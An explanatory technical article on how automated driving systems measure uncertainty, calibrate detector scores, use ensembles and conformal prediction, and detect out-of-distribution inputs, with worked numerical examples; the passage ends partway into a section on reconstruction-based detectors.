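# How self-driving cars represent uncertainty, detect unfamiliar situations and recover from errors

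## What does it mean for a self-driving car to know that it may be wrong?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software can do all of the driving for at least part of a trip. Engineers call that hardware and software the automated driving system (ADS). It relies on estimates, some of them wrong, of things like how far away a lorry is, whether a light is red, and where a cyclist will be in three seconds. The car "knows" that it may be wrong only in the sense that one component computes a quantity that rises when an estimate is likely to be bad, and another component changes how the car drives in response. The quantity has no effect on driving unless another component uses it.

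A self-driving car has to measure the uncertainty in its estimates. It also has to recognise when its surroundings are unlike those in its training data, because its uncertainty measurements are least reliable there. It then has to change its driving, for instance by slowing down. If that is not enough, it calls on a person or stops. Afterwards, engineers have to correct the system so that other cars do not repeat the error. The later steps depend heavily on the earlier ones, since a car that detects no uncertainty has no reason to slow down or ask for help.

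### One cone, from sensor to steering

Suppose a road crew has placed a plastic cone at the start of a lane closure. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which the car's software runs modules for perception, prediction, planning and control in sequence, each using the output of the one before.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, combines three types of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (ranging by laser) measures three-dimensional shape, cameras capture colour and the text of signs, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. The cone might appear as a few laser points and a small orange patch. Low sun can wash out the orange, and a van can hide the cone.

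Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks where the car can drive. It may miss the cone, place it half a metre too far to the right, or mistake it for a roadside post. It may also detect every cone in a slanting row but fail to recognise that the row closes the lane.

Prediction then forecasts how everything nearby will move over the next several seconds. The cone will stay put, but drivers beside it will merge. If perception has labelled the cone a small pedestrian, prediction will generate walking paths for it. If perception has missed the row of cones, prediction will forecast that the neighbouring cars carry straight on. Planning then chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Even a faultless planner will steer into the closed lane if its list of objects contains no cones. The same outcome,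 a car in a closed lane, led Waymo to recall more than 3,800 robotaxis in June 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

Many cars also carry an HD map, a centimetre-scale record of lanes, signs, signals and kerbs. Waymo treats its map as a prior expectation to combine with what the sensors detect. On the day of the closure, that expectation is wrong because the lane was open when the company mapped it.

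The perception module's uncertainty about the cone can be lost even when the detection is passed on to the planner. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining cameras and lidar, notes that the interfaces between modules often carry only selected descriptors such as position, velocity and acceleration. Perception may have given the cone a probability of 55%, but the planner receives only "cone, 40 metres ahead" or, if 55% falls below some cutoff, nothing. The same paper finds that modular pipelines have no practical way yet to stop errors accumulating from stage to stage within the time that driving allows. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Developers may also tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with planning, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End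 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Such a score might count a missed cone in a car park as heavily as one in the car's own lane.

These complaints are part of the case for end-to-end designs, in which developers train the whole path from sensor data to driving as one system. Tesla replaced its older code with such a design, though Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components of one large model exchange embeddings (long lists of learned numbers) alongside an explicit list of objects and road features. Embeddings can carry more information than a label can, perhaps including that the orange patch was ambiguous. But errors become harder to trace, which is one reason Waymo keeps the explicit list and adds a separate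 onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It is less clear how much that layer would help with a missed cone, because the model that drives the car also produces signals for the check, so a cone missing from the plan could be missing from the check too.

### Two kinds of doubt

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularised the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which most of this field now uses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. When Kendall and Gal trained networks to label each pixel of a street scene, aleatoric uncertainty was higher along the edges of objects and for things far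 from the camera. In one case where the network failed to identify a footpath, epistemic uncertainty was high but aleatoric uncertainty was not.

A cone 150 metres away may cover so few pixels that the camera image could equally show a bollard. That uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training images would not remove it. A collapsible cone with blue and white stripes, of a type absent from the training data, causes epistemic uncertainty even at ten metres in good light. The distinction depends on how engineers frame the problem. As *JUCAL* (2026) points out, additional measurements can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. Lidar, or a camera image taken 50 metres closer, may distinguish the cone from a bollard.

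A small calculation shows how the two come apart. Train two copies of a network separately and show both the same object. If each gives a 50% chance that it is a cone, the average is 50%. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, but for a very different reason. The usual measure of spread is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). The standard recipe takes the entropy of the averaged forecast as total uncertainty, the average of the separate entropies as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part:

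epistemic = total − aleatoric

The difference is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the two undecided copies and about 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits for the two that disagree. Disagreement between models therefore indicates that something remains to be learned.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the difference only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. They also object that researchers use each of the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. In the worst case for a car, both copies learned from the same images and both wrongly give 99% for "open road". Every term in the formula is then close to zero.

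Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, given current beliefs. This suits driving well. Whether an object is a cone or a paper bag hardly matters if the car can move into an empty lane. If a lorry is alongside, the same 50% could determine whether the car brakes hard. The two-way split is still a rough guide to remedies (a better view for one kind of uncertainty, better training for the other), and the field's literature uses its terms.

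### Where the system is meant to work, and who responds when it cannot

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers designed it to drive. For a robotaxi, it might be the mapped streets of one city in any weather except snow, so the car is outside its domain when it snows.

A car's software may not have learned everything it needs to operate within its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is within the domain, but the model may never learn it from the few images available. The model can also fail to learn a fairly common sign because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.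 A car that checks only its location and the weather would detect none of these problems.

A fallback takes over when the system can no longer drive as intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a sensor blocked by ice. The fallback may be a simpler planner, a person or a controlled stop. If the car cannot finish the trip, the fallback should bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stationary state that lowers the risk of a crash.

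Who carries out the fallback depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver monitors the road and must respond to any failure, including one the system has not detected. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person in the driver's seat must resume driving when it issues a takeover request. At Level 4 the system must handle the failure itself, within its design domain. Remote staff may give a Level 4 car advice or confirmation (remote assistance), but the car keeps control of steering and braking. SAE reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5.

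An automation level describes the roles that the design assigns to the person and the car, not how well either performs them, so a person who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver. The car's ability to recognize that it may be wrong matters more at higher levels because an attentive driver at Level 2 can catch an error that the software missed, while at Level 3 the person may be reading until the car prompts them to take over.

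### Silent errors and needless alarms

A self-driving car can have too much or too little confidence in its own judgment. In a silent error, it is wrong but confident. Kendall and Gal open their paper with an example from May 2016, when a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the driver died. They argue that the system might have made a better decision if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to that reading. Even then, the rest of the system would still have had to respond correctly in the seconds available.

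In a needless alarm, the car stops, brakes or calls for help without cause. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists collisions from behind and falls inside the vehicle among the consequences of such braking. It also works through ISO's suggested limit, under which unintended braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by human drivers. The human figure comes from traffic statistics, by dividing the total distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. Needless alarms also wear out the people who answer them, and stationary cars can block streets, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

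Most alarms go off when a doubt score exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold to miss fewer errors also causes more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of a million moments of driving contain a serious error. With a high threshold, the alarm catches 90 of the errors and also goes off in 0.1% of the harmless moments, or about 1,000 times. With a lower threshold, it catches 99 errors but goes off in 1% of the harmless moments, or about 10,000 times. Catching nine more errors therefore adds about 9,000 false alarms. The increase is this large because errors are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate applies to a very large number of harmless moments.

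Changing a monitor's alarm threshold can only trade missed errors for false alarms, or the reverse. Reducing both requires a score that better separates good estimates from bad ones, which usually means another sensor, better training data or a better measure of uncertainty. A claim that a monitor "catches 99% of errors" is therefore close to meaningless without its false alarm rate.

### Dangerous with no part broken

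The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a dead processor or a software fault, on the assumption that a car's functions would be safe if everything worked as designed. That assumption doesn't hold for a car that relies on sensors and machine learning, because it can mistake a trailer for the sky even when its camera is clean and its computer and code have no faults.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this second type of danger. The 2022 edition is current, though BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists it as under review. According to the standard, hazardous behaviour occurs when some circumstance on the road (a triggering condition) exposes an existing weakness in the system. The weakness may be in the specification, such as a missing definition of an uncommon sign, or in performance, such as a sensor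 range that is too short for the speed. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is nearby and whether somebody can regain control.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the four resulting areas. The cones are an illustration added here.

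| Area | Developers know of it? | Hazardous? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Cones close a lane in daylight, and tests show that the car merges safely |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Tests show that the car misses cones against low sun |
| 3 | No | Yes | The car misreads a cone layout that nobody thought to test |
| 4 | No | No | Nobody tested cones wrapped in tinsel, but the car avoids them anyway |

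Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. To deal with low sun, they can improve the camera, add a sensor, or restrict the design domain so that the car does not drive in those conditions. Area 3 is harder to shrink because nobody can list the situations in it. Developers search for these situations through long test drives and by exploring real traffic, and they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

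"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, whether or not the car itself is uncertain. A car may register high uncertainty at a layout that its developers never considered, in which case it can slow down and send back a record that lets them move the scenario from area 3 to area 2. It may also be fully confident there and wrong, which is the hardest case because neither the engineers nor the software has any warning of the error.

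Testing before release cannot find every hazardous scenario in area 3. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the road testing that the standard's reasoning requires. They found that the required distances become impractical at higher levels of automation, and that every method had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads. ISO's 2022 edition therefore added a clause requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars after release and check whether their earlier estimate of the remaining risk was right.

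## How does a perception system put a number on its doubt?

A detector turns a camera image or a lidar scan into a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Every detector produces this score, but without correction it is a poor measure of doubt, and it doesn't cover every kind of error. A box labelled "cone" may be wrong about class (the object is a bollard), position (the box is half a metre too far left) or existence (the box contains only orange leaves). Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroupEnsemble* that the usual score reflects doubt about class and existence only, so a detection with a score of 0.95 can still have its box in the wrong lane.

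### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean 90%

A classifier first computes a raw number, the logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax scores look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. With logits of 4 for "cone" and 2 for "bollard", softmax gives the cone 0.88. Doubling the logits to 8 and 4 raises that score to 0.98 without changing the preferred label. Training encourages larger logits because they still reduce the training loss after the network labels almost all of its training images correctly. The network makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores stay high.

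Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made the problem widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that a deep image classifier of the time was more accurate than a small network from the 1990s but also much more overconfident. Overconfidence is common, but the street-scene detector that Yang and colleagues started from was underconfident, meaning its detections were right more often than their scores implied.

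### Calibration and how to measure it

A detector is calibrated if about 70% of its detections with a score of 0.7 are correct, about 90% of those with a score of 0.9, and so on. If a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.90 and 780 of them are correct, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such gaps in one number. It sorts detections into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of detections in each bin:

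ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|

If the detector also gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.60 and 580 are correct, the second gap is 0.02. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.07.

The measured calibration error depends on what counts as a correct detection. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that finds objects in three dimensions from six cameras, using nuScenes, a public set of urban driving recordings. The calibration error was 8.6% when a detection counted as correct if its centre was close enough to the real object's centre, and 27.2% when a detection got less credit the further its centre was from the real one. The detector's confidence score was a much worse guide to an object's position than to whether the object was there.

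ECE also has two limitations. First, if 78% of all detections are correct, a detector that gives every box a score of 0.78 has an ECE of zero, even though its scores can't distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones. Second, ECE covers only the boxes that the detector outputs, so a missed pedestrian has no score and doesn't affect the result.

### Correcting the score with a temperature

The simplest correction, which Guo and colleagues popularised, divides every logit by one constant, the temperature T. For a yes-or-no score p, the logit is log(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.90 has a logit of 2.197, but the score should have been 0.78, which has a logit of 1.266. Dividing by T = 2.197 / 1.266 ≈ 1.74 therefore closes the gap of 0.12.

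The same T lowers the other group's scores from 0.60 to 0.56. Since 58% of those detections were correct, the scores go from about 0.02 too high to about 0.02 too low. The ECE still falls from 0.07 to about 0.01. One constant cannot close every gap, so engineers choose the T that best fits labelled data they kept out of training.

On the nuScenes camera detector, Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted corrections on 40% of the validation data and tested them on the rest. A single temperature reduced the calibration error from 8.6% to 7.9%, and a separate temperature for each of the ten object classes reduced it to 5.3%. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible non-decreasing curve, reduced it to 3.0% when they fitted each class separately. The gain from treating classes separately suggests that a score of 0.9 had meant a quite different chance of being correct for a cone than for a car.

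Temperature scaling needs only one division per logit and doesn't change the network. But using a single temperature for a yes-or-no score doesn't change how the detections rank, so an alarm that uses the score would catch the same errors at the same false-alarm rate as before. Calibration lets a planner treat a score of 0.78 as a 78% chance that the detection is correct, which matters if the planner weighs risks, but separating good detections from bad ones takes extra information.

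### A network that predicts its own variance

For position, the simplest source of extra information is the network itself. Instead of one estimate of the distance to a cone, it outputs an estimate μ and a variance σ², which together describe a bell curve. Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper brought this approach into deep learning for vision. The training data contain no correct answer for σ², so the network has to learn it through the loss function, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (here without a constant term), where y is the true distance:

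loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term penalises errors, but less so when σ² is large. The second term penalises a large σ², so the network cannot minimise the loss by predicting high uncertainty for every object. If the estimate is wrong by 2 metres, the loss is 8 − 0.69 = 7.31 with σ = 0.5 metres and 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 with σ = 2 metres. If the error is only 0.1 metres, the smaller σ gives the lower loss, −0.67 compared with 0.69. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error for similar-looking objects.

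The method adds a few outputs to the network and needs only one pass through it, so the running time barely increases. The variance it produces is mostly aleatoric. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this variance changed with occlusion, distance and image quality.

The variances need calibration too. If they are right, a 90% interval should contain the true position 90% of the time, and the same should hold at every other level. In the nuScenes camera test, the average difference between intended and actual coverage was 4.4 percentage points for the centre of the box, and rescaling the variances separately for each class reduced it to 1.7 points.

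The method's main weakness is that σ² is itself a learned output. If a type of object was absent from training, the network had no errors on it from which to learn σ², and it may output a small value.

### Repeated predictions: dropout and ensembles

Epistemic uncertainty shows up when several plausible versions of a network give different outputs for the same image. Dropout can produce these versions from a single trained network. During training, it switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, a technique usually called Monte Carlo dropout. The same image goes through the network perhaps 30 times, with different units off each time, and the spread of the outputs is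 the measure of doubt. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values.

Thirty passes take 30 times as long as one if they run one after another. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer usually chooses. All the passes use the same trained weights, so they can make the same mistakes.

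A deep ensemble, from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (2017), consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. If each also predicts its own variance, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the estimates

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a cone as 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres, with predicted variances of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 square metres. The average of the predicted variances, 1.0, is the aleatoric part. The estimates average 40 metres, and the mean of their squared differences from that is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2.0, the epistemic part. The total variance is 3.0 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 metres. Any one network alone would have given a standard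 deviation of about 1 metre. If all five estimates had been 40 metres, the epistemic part would have been zero, even if the cone was actually at 30 metres.

A full ensemble of five needs five times the training, memory and computation of a single network. Yang and colleagues, some of them at Mercedes-Benz, tested versions that need fewer resources. They trained detectors on 2,975 street images from the Cityscapes dataset and tested them on 500 more, then on the same scenes with simulated fog that cut visibility to 150 metres. All the methods used the same part of the network to extract features from the image, to isolate the effect of each technique. To save memory, the researchers ran the ensemble's five members one after another, but they ran the five dropout passes in parallel. The times cover only the part of the network that turns image features into detections.

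| Method | Time | Parameters | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 10.7 ms | 43 million | 11.8% | 17.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18.4 ms | 43 million | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 53.4 ms | 89 million | 9.8% | 12.1% |

The ensemble had the best calibration in both conditions but took five times as long to run. The researchers' own method uses one network to search the image from five different sets of learned starting points. Combined with dropout, it took 18.4 milliseconds and came between dropout and the ensemble on calibration (10.4% in clear scenes and 14.0% in fog), but it beat the ensemble on a broader measure that includes doubt about position.

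Repeated predictions also help estimate whether an object exists, because some of them may not contain it. Yang and colleagues group overlapping boxes with the same label, take the highest score in the group, and multiply it by the share of predictions that contain the object. If two predictions out of five contain a cone and the higher score is 0.90, the result is 0.90 × 2/5 = 0.36. In a test of their own method, this scaling reduced the calibration error from 13.4% to 10.4%. The spread of the boxes in the group measures the doubt about the object's position.

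Grouping can also fail. Beemelmanns and colleagues ran six-network ensembles and six-pass dropout on nuScenes and found calibration errors of 9.1% and 9.5%, slightly worse than the 8.6% of a single uncorrected network. The ensemble also detected objects less accurately. They blame the merging step, which often combined neighbouring objects into one because nuScenes scenes contain many small objects close together, such as traffic cones and barriers. Yang and colleagues' street-scene test covered only people and vehicles, so this problem did not arise. The nuScenes result is probably more relevant to a car approaching a lane closure.

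Results elsewhere are also mixed. Ensembles have usually outperformed dropout, and the literature review in *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which they were also the best of four methods at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. But when *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested both methods on predicting how a bumper beam deforms, its ten-network ensemble was more accurate but badly overconfident, while dropout with learned rates produced trustworthy intervals and took a tenth of the computation to train. That test had only two design variables, which may have left little room for the networks' predictions to differ.

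### Evidential learning

Evidential learning aims to estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced it in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). The network outputs a positive number α_k for each class k instead of a probability. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α values. That sum, called the Dirichlet strength, represents how much evidence the network has found.

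With three classes (cone, bollard and pedestrian), outputs of (40, 40, 20) and (2, 2, 1) both give probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. A softmax output contains only the probabilities, so it would be the same for both. Their strengths, which are the sums of the outputs, are 100 and 5. The higher strength fits a familiar object that looks like both a cone and a bollard, while the lower one fits an object about which the network has learned little.

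The extra computation is negligible. The weakness, as with predicted variance, is that no label in the training data gives the right amount of evidence. The network learns what to output from the designer's loss function, and the amount of evidence it outputs for an unfamiliar object may not be low.

The most detailed recent test for driving is Hammam's (2026) dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*. It covers a system that uses a single forward camera to label every pixel and outline each object. Hammam replaced softmax with a Dirichlet layer and trained the network to give concentrated distributions where it was right and flat ones where it was wrong. He also added random sampling in one middle layer to capture some of the variation that dropout would.

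On Cityscapes, the average calibration gap fell from 1.12 to 0.23 percentage points. Hammam averages bins without weighting them by size, so these figures are not comparable with the percentages above. The share of wrong pixels that the system marked as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 18% to 70%, compared with 44% for an earlier form of evidential learning. That average includes many thresholds that no car would use. Labelling accuracy also improved slightly. The dissertation does not compare the method with dropout or ensembles.

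Hammam also used the scores to filter detections. Discarding those with a certainty below 60% raised average precision, a summary measure that falls when a detector reports objects that are not there, from 45.1% to 57.2%. Recall, the share of real objects found, fell from 39.4% to 37.5%. The gain in average precision is much larger than the loss in recall, but the planner never receives the real objects that the filter discards.

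### An uncertainty-aware classifier in a racing car

Most of this research stops at the detector's output. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, put a classifier into the software of a driverless student racing car and used its uncertainty to control the car's speed. Traffic cones mark the edges of the track. The classifier uses a camera image to classify the track ahead as straight or bending left or right, with three grades of bend on each side.

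The classifier is a random-set neural network, which can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left", without dividing it among them. After training on a few hundred images, it classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network (14 fewer images) and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. The entropy of its predictions was clearly higher on a further 268 images, which showed fallen cones, random layouts and confusing junctions.

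In the car, entropy below 2.2 bits left the requested speed unchanged, higher values reduced it in steps to 60%, and 2.6 or more cut the throttle. The maximum for seven classes is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and an even split among four classes has 2 bits, so the rule did not reduce the speed until the classifier was more uncertain than an even four-way split. On a normal lap, the rule caused brief slowdowns and some near-stops, mostly at tight or ambiguous bends. On a track with random and fallen cones, it slowed the car for long stretches.

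The experiment shows that a measure of doubt can control a real vehicle in real time. It is much weaker evidence about safety. The researchers claim better calibration but report neither the calibration error nor whether the car left the track less often.

### Conformal prediction

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction provides a guarantee about how often it will be right. Vladimir Vovk and others developed it from the late 1990s. It works with any trained network and needs only a set of labelled examples not used in training.

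Suppose that engineers want an interval that contains the true distance to a cone at least 90% of the time, so that the permitted failure rate α is 0.1. They run the detector on n labelled cones, record the size of each error, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The quantile rule picks one of them:

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cones, the rule picks the 900th smallest error. If that is 0.6 metres, every future estimate f(x) gets the interval from f(x) − 0.6 to f(x) + 0.6, and the guarantee is

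P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

The proof relies on ranking the error on the next cone together with the 999 recorded ones. If the new cone is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. This holds even if the network is bad or the errors don't follow a bell curve, although a bad network gets wide intervals.

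The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new examples would not change their joint probability. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over all cases. If the calibration data are 90% daytime and 10% night, and the intervals contain the truth 95% of the time by day and 45% at night, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. That meets a 90% guarantee, but a car that drives only at night gets 45%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general case, in which coverage falls short whenever hard cases are more common on the road than in the calibration data.

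For a detected object, the method can produce a margin around the box and a set of possible classes. A box has four edges, and if each may fail 10% of the time, the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. A 90% guarantee for the box requires each edge to fail at most 2.5% of the time. With 10% per edge, Ries and colleagues found that the enlarged boxes contained the whole object in 75% of cases on KITTI, a German driving dataset. This is well above the guaranteed 60% because errors on the four edges tend to occur together. When they scaled the margins by the network's predicted variance, so that harder objects got wider margins, the boxes fitted more tightly and coverage was 72%.

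For an object's class, the output might be "cone or bollard". At a target of 99%, their preferred method produced sets averaging 1.8 classes, while a simpler method averaged 3.5. They ran this only on KITTI, because on two harder datasets the classifier would have been less certain and the sets too large to be useful. A long list of possible classes accurately reflects the classifier's doubt but does little to help a planner choose a path.

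Doubt about whether an object exists is harder to quantify. A guarantee about the boxes that match real objects ignores the objects that have no box. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies a conformal rule to the score threshold, so that missed objects count as failures. The paper uses the highest threshold at which the detector should miss no more than 20% of objects on average. Lowering the threshold cannot recover every missed object, because the detector gave 11% to 18% of objects no usable box at any score.

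Conformal prediction needs the least computation to run of these methods, since the car stores a few numbers and adds them to its estimates. Most of the work is in collecting and labelling calibration data that resemble the conditions in which the car will drive.

### When the data shift

All of these methods learn to estimate uncertainty from past data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared the main methods of the time on images, text and advertising data, making some of the test data progressively less like the training data, for example by blurring or rotating images. Every method's calibration got worse as the difference grew. Temperature scaling did well on familiar data but fell behind on data that differed more. Ensembles did best as the difference grew, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

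Other studies support the main finding. In Yang and colleagues' tests with fog, calibration error rose for the single network, dropout and the ensemble. When Beemelmanns and colleagues applied simulated faults and bad weather to nuScenes, the uncorrected camera detector's calibration error rose from 8.6% to 13.0%. Class-wise temperature scaling removed 38% of the error on ordinary data but only 21% on the corrupted data, leaving 10.3%. The advantage of ensembles has been less consistent, given their results in crowded three-dimensional scenes.

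Conformal guarantees fail in the same way. When Taylor and colleagues set their threshold on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, against the intended 20%. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which makes the guarantee close to useless even though it holds. The car must also identify the current conditions to choose a threshold, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. Ries and colleagues report that coverage held on CODA, a dataset of unusual road scenes, but they seem to have recalibrated on CODA itself, which restores exchangeability. A car that meets unusual scenes for the first time cannot recalibrate this way because it has no labelled sample of them.

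Shift can also make a model underconfident. Taylor and colleagues also trained a model to estimate the probability that each box contains a real object. Its estimates were almost perfectly calibrated on ordinary driving images. In fog, however, 17% of the boxes given a probability of about 9% contained a real object, so a car that relied on those estimates would have discarded too many real objects.

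One partial remedy is to let the correction depend on how familiar the object looks. Beemelmanns and colleagues measure how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles its descriptions of correctly detected training objects, and adjust the confidence accordingly. They trained and calibrated a detector on recordings from Boston and tested it in Singapore. Ordinary isotonic regression reduced the calibration error there from 10.1% to 5.1%, and the version that used familiarity reduced it to 3.6%. With the simulated corruptions the benefit was smaller, from 7.4% to 7.2%. The remedy depends on a good measure of familiarity, and it is difficult to recognise when an object is unfamiliar.

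## How can a car recognise something it was never trained on?

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, and softmax divides all the probability among them. A sofa in the road therefore gets labelled as a car, a wall or plain road, sometimes with a high score. An input like this, which is unlike the model's training data, is called out-of-distribution. To catch such inputs, developers can add a detector that outputs only a score for how unfamiliar the input is.

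An object may be unfamiliar because, like the sofa, it belongs to no class in the training data. A scene may also look unfamiliar even when every object in it belongs to a known class, such as when a model trained on daytime images runs at night, in fog or in another country. Hodge and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct label for a given input does not. A fault that blurs the camera image can have the same effect.

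The hardest case is a familiar object in an unusual context. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Tesla cars whose driver assistance disengaged because a lorry was carrying unlit traffic lights, and others that braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The software correctly detected the traffic lights and stop signs but wrongly treated them as signals to obey.

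### Scores from the network's output

The cheapest detector reuses the classifier's own output. The maximum softmax method takes the largest class probability and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity:

unfamiliarity = 1 − max_k p(class k)

It adds almost no computation, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4 for "cone" and 2 for "bollard" give the cone 0.88, and so do logits of 10 and 8. The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), also takes account of their overall size:

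energy = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The first pair has an energy of −4.1 and the second −10.1. Training tends to produce large logits for familiar objects, which give low energies, so the higher energy of the first pair suggests a less familiar object.

### Distance from the training data

Before a network outputs class scores, it turns the image into a long list of numbers called features. A distance-based detector stores the features of familiar images and measures how far away a new image's features are. The k-nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to the k-th closest stored example. The Mahalanobis distance instead summarises the familiar features f by their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they spread and vary together:

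distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations. If one feature has a standard deviation of 4 and another of 1, and they vary independently, a change of 4 counts as one unit in the first and four in the second. Similarly, density methods fit a probability distribution to the familiar features and flag inputs to which it gives a low probability.

### Reconstruction error

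An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. One trained only on familiar scenes should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy can serve as a score for how unfamiliar a scene is.

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, turn this difference into an estimate of competency, the probability that the classifier's label is correct. Their method rests on a lower bound:

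P(label correct) ≥ P(label correct, given a familiar image) × P(image familiar)

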